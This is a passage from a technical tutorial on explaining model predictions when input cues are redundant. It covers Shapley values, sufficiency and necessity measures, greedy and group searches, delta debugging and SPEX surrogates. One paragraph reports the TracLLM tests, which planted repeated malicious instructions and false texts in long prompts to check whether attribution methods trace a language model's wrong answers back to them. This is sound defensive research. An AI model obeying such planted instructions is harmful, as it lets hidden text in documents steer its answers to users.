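| All eight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In one half of the design, only C appears to matter, while in the other, all three cues appear to matter equally. In both halves, the estimate for A is mixed with the interaction between B and C.

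With four factors, a better choice of eight runs can separate the single effects from the pairwise interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses such a set to test four components of a coding agent. However, the pairwise interactions are still mixed with each other, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to find which cues back each other up.

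### What Shapley values hide

The previous section gave Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for a model of this form. These values come from the six possible orders of adding three cues. A changes the answer to "yes" only in the order B, A, C, and B does so only in the order A, B, C. C changes it in the other four orders.

The Möbius terms give the same values more quickly. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each term equally among the cues in it. A gets 1/2 from AB and −1/3 from −ABC, for a total of 1/6. C gets 1 from its own term and −1/3 from −ABC, for a total of 2/3.

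These values correctly show that A and B matter, which the single-cue tests missed. But they don't show how the cues work together. Here are three models with the same Shapley values:

| Test | (A and B) or C | C and (A or B) | A/6 + B/6 + 2C/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Remove C | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Keep only A | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Keep only C | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

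C is sufficient but not necessary in the first model, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. In the third, every cue makes a fixed contribution, with no redundancy. Using a different average does not solve the problem. The Banzhaf value, which weights every subset of the other cues equally, is 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 3/4 for C in both of the first two models. In the third, it equals the Shapley value.

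In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prefer to report the minimal sufficient sets themselves. They also measure how much of the model's behaviour a list of such sets covers. In the example, five of the eight subsets produce "yes". Four of them contain {C} and two contain {A,B}, with one containing both, so the two sets together account for every "yes".

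### Graded sufficiency and necessity

Many models return a score instead of a yes or no. For these, Bharti, Yi and Sulam define degrees of sufficiency and necessity in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. Let f(x) be the prediction for the full input x, f_S(x) the average prediction when only the features in S keep their values, and f_∅(x) the baseline, with no features kept. With S′ for the features outside S, the two measures are

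Δ_suf(S) = |f(x) − f_S(x)|

Δ_nec(S) = |f_S′(x) − f_∅(x)|

S is sufficient to within ε if Δ_suf is at most ε, and necessary to within ε if Δ_nec is at most ε. The combined objective is a weighted average,

Δ_uni(S) = α Δ_suf(S) + (1 − α) Δ_nec(S)

where α lies between 0 and 1. The search looks for the set with the lowest Δ_uni among those up to a chosen size. If that set scores ε, it is sufficient to within ε/α and necessary to within ε/(1 − α). With α = 1/2, the "(A and B) or C" model gives these values:

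| Set | Δ_suf | Δ_nec | Δ_uni |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} or {B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {C} | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {A,B} | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {A,C} or {B,C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of two cues, the search returns either {A,C} or {B,C}. Both sets have a perfect score, but each leaves out either A or B, which the model uses in exactly the same way. A single best set can therefore be incomplete even when it is both sufficient and necessary, so the experimenter should report all the sets that tie.

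Bharti and colleagues applied their method to a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, using a dataset of 752,803 scans. Testing every subset of pixels is impossible, so they optimised a mask for each of 20 scans that the network had classified as positive, replacing the hidden pixels with those of the average training image. In the examples they show, the sufficient masks included one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, whereas the necessary masks included at least part of every one. For a patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask included only the left side and the necessary mask included both.

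Redundant cues should produce this pattern, since one haemorrhage is enough for a positive result and all of them must be removed before the evidence disappears. However, removing the necessary set lowered the network's output only to about 0.64, its output for the average image. If the network reports bleeding whenever its output exceeds 0.5, it would still have reported bleeding after the removal, and the set would be necessary in the graded sense but not contrastive.

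In a second experiment, on a network that recognises smiles, Bharti and colleagues used a generative model to fill in the removed parts of each face. The sufficient set was the smile. When they removed it, the generative model consistently drew another smile, and the prediction did not change. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes. When they removed this set, half of the generated faces had no smile. The network may use the dimples or eyes, or it may use only the mouth, with the generative model using the dimples and eyes to fill in the smile. Covering the mouth with a neutral patch would help to separate these explanations.

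### Noise and sample size

Suppose a model is right half the time in each condition, and the experimenter makes 100 independent runs per condition. The standard error of each accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The effect of removing one cue is the difference between two conditions, so its standard error is 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. A two-way interaction combines four conditions and has a standard error of 0.05 × √4 = 0.10. Each cue added to the interaction multiplies the standard error by √2, so a ten-way interaction has a standard error of 1.6, which is larger than the full range of accuracy, from 0 to 1.

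An experiment large enough to detect a single effect may therefore miss an interaction of the same size. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the chance of detecting the single effect is 80%, the chance of detecting the interaction is only 51% with the same number of observations per condition. This assumes the second factor eliminates the effect. If it reduces the effect by 70%, the experiment needs four times as many observations per condition.

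*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives an even larger figure. It compares the interaction with a main effect, which is a cue's effect averaged over both states of the other cue. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times the sample. The other factor of four comes from assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Strong redundancy is easier to detect. In a pure "or" model, a cue's average effect is 1/2 and the interaction is −1, so the interaction's larger size offsets its larger standard error.

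Using the same inputs in every condition usually helps, because differences in difficulty between inputs then largely cancel out. The experimenter can compute the interaction for each input, average the results and estimate the standard error from their spread.

### Multiple comparisons

Ten cues have 45 pairwise interactions and 1,013 interactions in total. If none were real and the experimenter tested each at the 5% level, about 51 would appear significant by chance. It is safer to choose a few interactions in advance, or use one set of inputs to find candidates and another to confirm them. A stricter threshold also works, and the simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.

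If an experimenter chooses a comparison after seeing the results, the correction has to count every comparison they could have chosen. To show that combined instructions do harm, Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's best result with one instruction, 82.9%, with its worst result with three, 73.2%, and got p = 0.004. There were six conditions with one instruction and eight with three, so this was the most extreme of 48 possible comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold for 48 comparisons is about 0.001, so the difference is not significant after correction.

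Another common mistake is to infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. Suppose that removing A lowers accuracy by 5 points when B is present and by 15 points when B is absent, with 100 runs per condition. Only the second drop is significant. But the drops differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the experiment provides little evidence that B is a backup for A.

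### The choice of scale

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the experimenter measures the output. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that two cues each add 2 to the log-odds:

| Cues left | Log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 98.2% |
| One | 2 | 88.1% |
| Neither | 0 | 50.0% |

The two cues do not interact in log-odds. But removing either cue alone lowers accuracy by 10.1 points, and removing both lowers it by 48.2, which is 28 points more than the sum of the two separate drops.

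Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues call an interaction removable if a change of scale that preserves the order of the results can eliminate it. They note that the interactions no such change can eliminate are those that cross over, as when removing A lowers accuracy while B is present but raises it once B is gone. An exact "or" can't be eliminated either, because results that are equal on one scale remain equal on any other. Measured accuracies are weaker evidence of an exact "or", since three conditions close to 100% may have quite different underlying scores.

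The choice of scale makes a large difference in the UrbanCars results. Adding the two losses in log-odds predicts 52% accuracy when both cues conflict with the label, which is lower than either earlier prediction. The measured accuracy is lower still, so an interaction remains, but the unexplained loss shrinks from 43 points to about 15.

Accuracy is the natural scale for measuring how often the answer survives a removal. Log-odds, or the model's own score, are better for studying how the model combines evidence. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one that gives the more interesting finding.

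## Greedy search for a small set of cues

Testing every subset of twenty cues requires more than a million conditions, but a greedy search requires at most a few hundred. It adds or removes one cue at a time, choosing the step that looks best at that moment, and never reverses a step. When cues are redundant, the search may have no useful first step, or it may find one set of cues that produces the output and miss the others.

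### Backward elimination and forward selection

Backward elimination looks for a small sufficient set by starting from the full input:

1. Keep all k cues.
2. Remove each kept cue in turn, leaving the other kept cues in place, and run the model.
3. If any of these removals preserves the output, make one of them permanent, choosing the one that changes the model's score least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every removal changes the output. The cues still in the input are the result.

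With k cues, the first round takes k runs, the second takes k − 1, and so on, so the total is at most k(k + 1)/2, plus one run for the full input. That is at most 56 runs for ten cues and 211 for twenty.

Forward selection starts from the opposite end:

1. Remove all k cues.
2. Restore each missing cue in turn and run the model.
3. Make permanent the restoration that brings the score closest to its value on the full input.
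4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output matches that of the full input.

Forward selection and backward elimination have the same maximum number of runs, but forward selection needs far fewer when a few cues are enough. To find a sufficient set of two cues among twenty, forward selection takes 39 runs and backward elimination takes 209.

If removing a cue never restores a lost answer, a shorter version of backward elimination needs only k runs. The experimenter goes through the cues once, in any order, removing each one and putting it back only if the answer is lost. A cue that was put back will still be necessary when fewer cues are left, so the final set is minimal.

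### Both searches on "(A and B) or C"

In the previous section's model, which answers "yes" if (A and B) or C, no single removal from the full input changes the answer. Backward elimination therefore begins with a three-way tie, and the choice decides the result:

| First cue removed | Cues left | Next removal that preserves "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B | {C} |
| B | A, C | A | {C} |
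| C | A, B | None | {A,B} |

Both results are minimal sufficient sets, but each leaves out cues that the model can use. An experimenter who always breaks ties alphabetically would get {C} on every input of this kind, and could easily wrongly conclude from the repetition that A and B don't matter.

Forward selection finds {C} in its first round and stops. In a model that needs either both A and B or both C and D, it would have no basis for choosing a cue in the first round, because no single cue produces the answer.

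A forward search for a contrastive set starts from the full input and repeatedly removes the cue whose removal most weakens the original output, until the output changes. In "(A and B) or C", removing any one cue has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first. Removing a cue at random may help, because once A is gone, removing C changes the answer. But if the input also contains many irrelevant cues, the search may remove several of those first, with no measurable progress.

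A safer way to search for a contrastive set is to start with every cue removed and restore them one at a time, leaving each one in only if the answer stays lost. Restoring A doesn't bring back the "yes", but restoring B or C after that does, so the search returns {B,C}. Restoring B first gives {A,C}. Like backward elimination, this finds only one set per search, but it doesn't depend on any cue having an effect by itself.

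### When backward elimination finds a minimal set

Backward elimination stops when removing any one of the remaining cues would change the output. The remaining set is minimal only if removing several cues at once would also change the output. Bassan and colleagues prove that this always holds for explanations averaged over a dataset, but not always for explanations of a single input.

The sufficiency of a set of features S can be measured by keeping those features, redrawing the others at random from the data given the kept ones, and recording how often the model's answer stays the same. S counts as sufficient if this probability, v(S), reaches a chosen threshold.

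Suppose that a model answers "yes" when a text contains both an opening and a closing bracket, or neither, and that each bracket occurs independently in a fifth of all texts. For a text with both brackets, the values are:

| Brackets kept | v for this text | v averaged over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| One | 20% | 68% |
| Neither | 68% | 56% |

With a threshold of 60%, backward elimination on this text keeps both brackets because dropping either one lowers v to 20%, even though dropping both would have passed. This cannot happen in the averaged column, where keeping more brackets never lowers the value.

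The proof for averages is short when the features and the answer are all yes or no. Let P₁ and P₀ be the probabilities that feature t is present or absent, given the features already kept, and let g₁ and g₀ be the probabilities of "yes" in those two cases. Keeping t as well raises the average value by

2 P₁ P₀ (g₁ − g₀)²

averaged over the possible values of the kept features. A square cannot be negative, so the value never falls. Bassan and colleagues extend the result to features with many values and to any number of answers.

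This guarantee holds only when the experimenter redraws the removed features from the data. If a fixed mask replaces the cues instead, averaging over a dataset does not restore it. For example, Lehmen and colleagues' models predicted programmers' answers better with no sources than with the code alone.

Anyone implementing the search should also check its stopping rule. The loop in Bassan and colleagues' pseudocode ends as soon as any one removal takes the value below the threshold, so a single necessary cue would stop the search at once, with every unnecessary cue still in the set. Their argument for minimality depends on the rule in step 4 above, which stops the search only when every removal would take the value below the threshold.

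A minimal set need not be the smallest one. {A,B} and {C} are both minimal, although {C} is smaller. There may also be very many minimal sets. If a model takes a majority vote of 21 cues that all point to "yes", any 11 of them are sufficient but no 10 are, so there are 352,716 minimal sets, and each search returns only one. Bassan and colleagues show that averaged explanations can have just as many minimal sets, a number that grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n for n features.

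The exception is the strictest standard, which requires the kept features to determine the model's answer on every possible input. Only one minimal set meets this standard, the set of all features that can ever affect the answer. For "(A and B) or C", it is {A,B,C}. This set leaves out no relevant cue, but in practice it often includes nearly all the features, and it doesn't show how they combine.

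### Why duplicate cues mislead forward search

For contrastive sets, the corresponding value is how often the model's answer changes when the features in a set are redrawn and the others stay fixed. If the features are independent, this value has diminishing returns when averaged over a dataset, so a feature adds less when the set already contains others. Forward search is then guaranteed to find a set that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Bassan and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for sufficient sets, where returns increase, and it too assumes independence.

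Redundant cues tend to violate this assumption, because cues that can replace each other often occur together. Take the model "x₁ or x₂", where each bit is 1 half the time:

| Relation between the bits | Redraw x₁ | Redraw x₂ | Redraw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Equal 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.495 |
| Always equal | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With independent bits, redrawing x₁ can change the answer only when x₂ is 0, which happens half the time. The new x₁ then differs from the old one half the time, so the answer changes with probability 1/4. Redrawing both bits makes the old and new answers independent. Each is "yes" with probability 3/4, so they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The second bit therefore adds only 1/8, compared with 1/4 for the first.

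When the bits are always equal, x₂ reveals x₁, so redrawing x₁ given x₂ puts back the old value. Neither bit has any effect by itself, and the whole effect appears when both change. The middle row is close to the situation in UrbanCars, where the background and the object point to the same answer in about 90% of training images. Either cue alone would score low in a forward search, although together they matter a great deal. The guarantee does not help here because its more exact form divides by the smallest single-feature value, which is zero for identical bits.

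Redrawing each bit independently would give effects of 1/4 for each bit alone and 1/2 for both together, even for identical bits. The single-bit effects come from inputs where both bits are 0, because a redraw can then add a missing cue. But the model would receive combinations that never occur in the data, so the problem of off-manifold inputs returns.

### How hard the search is in general

Bassan and colleagues also study how quickly any method could find these sets as the number of features grows. For averages over a fixed dataset, backward elimination finds a minimal set in a reasonable number of steps for any model that runs quickly.

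For a single input, no fast method can do this for every neural network or tree ensemble unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Earlier work had shown the same for sufficient sets in decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. Finding the smallest set is even harder. For a single input, no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

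These results concern the worst case and large numbers of features. With ten cues, the experimenter can still test all 1,024 subsets. But the results do mean that a greedy search over hundreds of cues in one input has no general guarantee, and that a better algorithm will not remove the difficulty for every model.

### Ranking cues by the change in score

Alavi uses a greedy search to list all the shortcuts a network relies on. Each round applies every candidate edit to a set of images and adds the cues that had an effect to the list. Alavi then randomises the listed cues in the training images, so that they no longer predict the label, retrains the network and tests the remaining candidates again. Alavi calls this randomisation "coverage". It gives the network no reason to learn those cues, but does not remove them from the test images.

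In a simplified linear model, ranking edits by how far they move the score finds the shortcuts in order of strength. The score is a sum of the cues' contributions, and randomising a cue reverses its contribution half the time, so the average change is proportional to the cue's weight. Covering one cue does not change the relative weights of the others. In simulations with five shortcuts, the search recovered the full order in 94 of 100 cases, and the errors involved shortcuts that were nearly tied.

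The search also needs a stopping rule. Alavi's rule stops when no remaining edit changes the score more than edits known to be irrelevant, such as slight noise. A simpler rule stops when no single edit flips a prediction. In theory, the simpler rule works if the training data are noisy, because some inputs then already contain conflicting cues, and one more conflict can change the prediction. If the cues always agree, the rule can stop too early. In the vote from the first section, for example, two shortcuts of 0.8 outweigh a genuine contribution of 1 only when both are reversed, so no single edit flips the prediction.

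Real datasets usually contain some conflicts, but perhaps too few. If eight cues each agree with the label 95% of the time, four or more of them conflict with it in only about 4 of every 10,000 images. This may explain why the flip-based rule found nothing in three of the five runs of Alavi's eight-cue experiment.

#### The four-shortcut experiment

To see how coverage affects a real network, Alavi trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in small images with four artificial shortcut cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped grating. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi covered all 16 subsets of the cues, trained five networks for each subset, and tested every network on all 16 combinations of agreeing and conflicting cues. The table shows results for eight of these subsets. Ordinary images have the same mix of cues as the training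 data, and the worst combination is the one with the lowest accuracy.

| Cues randomised in training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Patch | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| Patch, border | 96.1% | 2.4% |
| Tint, border, grating | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, tint, grating | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Patch, tint, border | 95.6% | 2.9% |
| Patch, border, grating | 84.5% | 22.1% |
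| All four | 73.0% | 70.9% |

When the patch was the only reliable shortcut left, the network scored 95.0% on ordinary images, which is exactly how often the patch agrees with the label. The network evidently used the patch and not the animal. The same happened when only the border was left. When only the tint was left, the network did learn something about cats and dogs, because the tint was the weakest shortcut.

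Accuracy on the worst combination would be a poor guide for a greedy search. Covering any one cue raised it by at most 0.3 points, and covering any two left it at 2.4% or lower. Most of the improvement came only with the fourth cue. But the average score on the worst combination improved in all 32 cases where one cue was added to those already covered, even when accuracy stayed near zero.

The score-based search found all four shortcuts in each of five runs. In four runs, it found them all in the first round, although changing the tint moved the score only slightly more than the irrelevant edits did (1.4 to 1.6, against at most 1.2). The flip-based test missed the tint at first in three of these four runs and needed another round. In the fifth run, the original network hardly used the grating, and randomising it moved the score by just 0.08. After retraining with the other three cues covered,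 randomising the grating moved the score by 2.97. Retraining created a reliance that was barely present before, so the second round revealed what the new network used, not a hidden cue in the old one.

These networks were well suited to the method because their cues combined almost additively. Alavi predicted accuracy with several conflicting cues by adding up each image's single-cue score changes, and the predictions were off by only 1 point on average. The search's success is therefore good evidence for using it on cues whose effects on the score add up but that rarely flip the answer alone. It is little evidence for using the search on cues that saturate the score itself.

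### Local search compared with exhaustive search

Local search avoids some of these problems by starting with a whole set of removals and changing it by swaps. In 2021, Hase and colleagues tested a version called parallel local search on BERT, a language model from 2018. It looks for a set of words of a given size to remove or keep:

1. Choose ten random sets of that size.
2. In each set, swap one removed word for one kept word, choosing a combination that the search has not tried before.
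3. Accept the swap only if it improves the result.
4. Continue until the search has used 1,000 runs of the model, or 100 per starting set.

Each start already removes several words, so the search can detect a joint effect that removing any single word would not reveal. It can also undo an early mistake, which backward elimination and forward selection cannot.

Hase and colleagues could compare the result with an exhaustive search on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. An exhaustive search was impossible on BoolQ, which consists of yes–no questions about passages of about 120 words. The table shows how far the model's confidence fell, in percentage points, when they removed the chosen words, averaged over set sizes from 5% to 50% of the text.

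| Method | Short reviews (SST-2) | Longer passages (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 56.29 | – |
| Parallel local search | 56.28 | 72.78 |
| Random search | 56.11 | 55.78 |
| LIME | 52.42 | 52.02 |

When the task was instead to find words to keep, local search matched exhaustive search exactly on the short reviews. This was an easy test because a ten-word sentence has at most 252 subsets of any one size, so 1,000 runs could cover them all. Random search did almost as well. On the longer passages, local search beat random search by 17 points, which shows that the swaps help, but not how close the result was to the best possible one. LIME, which scores each word separately, did worse than random search on both datasets, though several other methods did even worse.

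### Making a greedy search more reliable

The simplest precaution is to repeat the search with different orders or tie-breaking rules. On "(A and B) or C", the one-pass version of backward elimination returns {C} for four of the six possible orders and {A,B} for the other two. The chance of missing {A,B} is about 13% with five random orders and less than 2% with ten. Ten passes over twenty cues take only 200 runs.

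The experimenter can also search deliberately for sufficient sets not yet found. After finding {C}, they remove C and search again, which yields {A,B}. They then remove one cue from each known set, trying every minimal combination. If any of these removals preserves the answer, the remaining cues contain another sufficient set. Here, removing either A and C or B and C loses the answer, so the list is complete. This check relies on the hitting-set relation in the previous section and shares its assumption that removing more cues never restores a lost answer. With many sufficient sets, there can again be too many combinations to test.

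Removing every pair of cues catches cases where either of two cues is enough to keep the answer the same. This takes 45 conditions for ten cues and 190 for twenty. In "(A and B) or C", removing C with either A or B changes the answer, which gives the search the first step it lacked. If three cues are each sufficient, removing any pair leaves the answer unchanged, so the test has to remove triples, and twenty cues have 1,140 of them. Knowing in advance which cues carry the same information can reduce the number to test.

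Recording scores instead of labels lets the search rank single removals even when none of them flips the answer. Almost any edit changes the scores, though, so this also requires a strong placebo. Alavi ran a version of the search that judged edits such as background swaps against a baseline of slight blurring and brightness changes. It wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type. When Alavi used edits like these placebos as the baseline instead, none of the placebos passed.

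The experimenter should confirm the result on fresh inputs, because a search that picks the largest of many noisy effects will overestimate it. Suppose removing any one of twenty cues has no effect, and the model has a 50% chance of being right on each of 100 independent runs per condition. The removal that looks most damaging will appear to lower accuracy by about 9 points on average, even though its expected effect on fresh inputs is zero.

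Confirming a set takes less computation than searching for one. To check that {A,B} is a minimal sufficient set, the experimenter runs the full input, A and B together, A alone, B alone and neither, along with the placebos. In the four-shortcut experiment, Alavi held back half of the validation images for this check, because the other half had been used during the search to choose the edits and, through retraining, the final network.

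The confirmation runs should include removing or reversing the cues together. In one of Alavi's simulations, the model was wrong on 8.5% of inputs. Reversing one cue changed 24% of its answers, and reversing another changed 19.5%. Adding these figures gives an error rate of 52%, but the model was wrong on every input when both cues were reversed.

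## Group tests and sampled subsets when there are many cues

With hundreds of cues, even the first round of a greedy search takes hundreds of runs. The experimenter can often use far fewer by removing many cues in each run. They can keep splitting the cues into groups, choosing each removal based on the last result. They can also run a balanced selection of the subsets, or remove cues at random and fit a simpler model to the outputs. All three methods can find a pair of redundant cues, but random removal works badly when many cues can replace each other.

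### Splitting the cues in half

Group testing comes from medicine. Robert Dorfman noted that pooling soldiers' blood samples reduces the number of tests needed to find cases of syphilis (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024, *Learning to Understand*), since one negative result clears everyone in the pool.

Suppose an input has 16 cues and exactly one produces the output. The experimenter removes cues 1–8. If the output changes, the cause is one of those eight; otherwise it is one of the other eight. The experimenter then restores all the cues, removes half of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until one is left. This finds the cause in four runs, whereas leave-one-out testing may take 15.

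Suppose that cue 3 and cue 12 are each enough to produce the output. The table shows this search alongside one that permanently discards half of the cues.

| Run | Remove, then restore | Apparent cause | Keep only | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: output survives | 9–16 | 1–8: output survives | Discard 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: output survives | 13–16 | 1–4: output survives | Discard 5–8 |
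| 3 | 13–14: output survives | 15–16 | 1–2: output lost | Look at 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 15: output survives | 16 | 3: output survives | 3 is enough |

The remove-half search ends at cue 16, which has no effect. An experimenter who removes each half in turn in the first round avoids this error, but the search stalls because neither removal changes anything. The keep-half search succeeds because it never restores the discarded backup. With only two halves, removing one is the same edit as keeping the other, so the searches differ only in what the experimenter does after each run.

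The keep-half search still misses cue 12. To find it, the experimenter removes cue 3 from the full input, checks that the output remains, and searches the remaining cues. The whole search takes 11 runs, including one to confirm that cue 12 is enough alone and one that removes both cues. Removing each pair in turn would take 120 runs.

Keeping half of the cues fails when the output needs cues 3 and 12 together, since neither half contains both.

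### Delta debugging

Delta debugging handles cues that work together by trying smaller groups when large ones fail. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), programmers first used it to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages of mostly irrelevant material. The version in Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, works as follows:

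1. Split the kept cues into two groups.
2. Remove each group in turn. If the output survives, discard that group and return to step 1.
3. If no group can go, split the cues into twice as many groups and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when every group is a single cue and none can go.

Khadka and colleagues apply this to internal parts of image networks, but the procedure is the same for cues. In their example, the output depends on parts 2 and 4 out of eight. The search discards 5–8 in one step, fails to remove either half of 1–4, and then discards 1 and 3 separately. This takes 11 runs, whereas one pass of backward elimination would take eight.

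Delta debugging saves runs when only a few of many cues are needed. If one of 1,024 cues is the cause, it takes about 20 runs to find it. For M parts, Khadka and colleagues put the general number of runs at about M log M in favourable cases and M² in the worst. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) uses a version that also tries keeping only one group at a time, to find a small piece of a program that leads to the same prediction as the whole.

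Like backward elimination, delta debugging finds only one sufficient set per search, so the experimenter has to repeat it to find any backups.

### A test with planted redundancy

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested a group search on long prompts in which they knew what caused the language model's output. In three of their datasets, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a document of more than 10,000 words, split the document into 100-word passages, and tried to find the passages responsible for the model's wrong answer. In the other three, they planted five false texts among the documents the model used.

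TracLLM divides the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, halves them, and repeats until each group contains one passage. One of its scores is a modified Shapley value. An ordinary Shapley value averages the difference a passage makes when the passages are added in different orders. When five passages are redundant, each makes a difference only if it comes before the other four, which happens in a fifth of the possible orders, so its average would be about 1/5. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the differences, which raises the score to about 1. It also calculates scores from keep-one and leave-one-out tests, and uses the highest of the three.

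The table shows the share of the responsible texts that each method found. Wang and colleagues did not report leave-one-out results for the two tests in which the texts worked only as a pair.

| Method | Five texts, each usually enough alone | Two texts that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13–34% | – |
| Keep-one | 76–87% | 14% and 36% |
| TracLLM | 77–89% | 95% and 91% |

Keep-one tests did almost as well as TracLLM on the redundant texts and were much faster, taking about 4 seconds per output on one dataset, compared with 404 for TracLLM. The group search was worth the extra time only when texts had to work together, or when there were few of them. When there were ten malicious instructions, Wang and colleagues removed the five passages found, checked whether the output had changed, and searched again if it had not. This took 2.11 searches on average.

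### Balanced fractions of the full design

A fractional factorial design fixes all its runs in advance. With three cues, testing only half of the subsets could hide a redundancy completely, as an earlier example showed. With four cues, A, B, C and D, a good choice is the eight subsets that keep an even number of cues. If +1 stands for a kept cue and −1 for a removed one, the product A × B × C × D is always +1 in these runs, so A × B always equals C × D. The interaction between A and B therefore can't be separated from the interaction between C and D. The same is true of AC and BD, and of AD and BC. Each single-cue effect also can't be separated from the three-way interaction of the other cues, such as A from BCD.

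The two models below each produce a score. The redundant pair, whose members can replace each other, is A and B in the first model and C and D in the second.

| Cues left | (A or B) + C/2 + D/2 | A/2 + B/2 + (C or D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 |
| One of A and B, one of C and D (four runs) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All four | 2 | 2 |

The two models have the same scores in all eight runs, so no analysis of those runs can identify the redundant pair. One extra run that removes only A can identify it, because the first model's score stays at 2 while the second's falls to 1.5.

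In *CUBE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) extend such designs to more cues. For each chosen subset, they run one test that keeps only those cues and another that removes only those cues. This prevents single-cue effects and three-way interactions from distorting the estimates of pairwise interactions. They also assign cues to the design at random, so the remaining errors cancel out on average.

With 15 cues, CUBE needs 32 runs instead of 32,768, but it can't distinguish each pairwise interaction from six others. If one redundant pair drives the output, seven pairs will appear to interact equally strongly. The experimenter can then remove each of the seven from the full input, starting with pairs in which both cues have an effect of their own. Testing all seven brings the total to 39 runs, compared with 105 for removing every possible pair.

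### Fitting a model to random removals

With dozens or hundreds of cues, the experimenter can remove random sets of them, called masks, and fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the original model's output from which cues remain. The simplest surrogate is a weighted sum with one weight per cue, as in LIME and in ContextCite, a similar method for language models.

A weighted sum cannot represent redundancy. For "A or B", the best fit over all four subsets gives each cue a weight of 1/2 and predicts 1.25 with both cues, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither. This fit correctly gives both cues some credit, but wrongly predicts that removing either one from the full input will lower the output. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same splitting of credit when a document stated a fact in several places.

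#### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, fits a surrogate that includes interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output for a set S of kept cues as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set of cues T:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(|S∩T|)

The sign of each term depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the cues in T. For "A or B", F is 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for {A}, {B} and {A,B}. With 100 cues there are about 10³⁰ coefficients, far too many to estimate, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few cues. It then finds them in three steps:

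1. **Combine the coefficients.** SPEX chooses a batch of 256 masks so that their outputs reveal 256 sums of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
2. **Identify the large ones.** SPEX runs the batch again with certain cues switched from kept to removed or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched cues. The pattern of sign changes over several such runs reveals the set. SPEX takes the patterns from an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate some noise.
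3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX does this for three independent batches. Once it has identified a coefficient in one batch, it subtracts it from the others, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum.

For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, this takes about 20,000 runs. On three text datasets, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score features separately. The usual measure of faithfulness is R², the share of the variation across random masks that the surrogate explains.

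The evidence for sparsity is fairly good. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) tested three models with about 20 features each and found that a few thousand interactions, out of roughly a million, were enough for an R² close to 1. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found sparse interactions in two language models.

The evidence that SPEX finds the right combinations is weaker. SPEX recovered sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that these annotations were a flat list. They can confirm which pieces of text mattered, but not how the model combined them.

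#### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that large interactions tend to come with smaller ones. In two tasks, when they dropped one feature from a leading interaction, more than 80% of the resulting sets were leading interactions too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern as follows:

1. Remove each feature with probability 1/2, and repeat for 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masks, where n is the number of features. With 64 features, the smallest budget is 2 × 64 × 6 = 768 runs.
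2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tasks.
4. Refit these coefficients to the original outputs if that improves the predictions.

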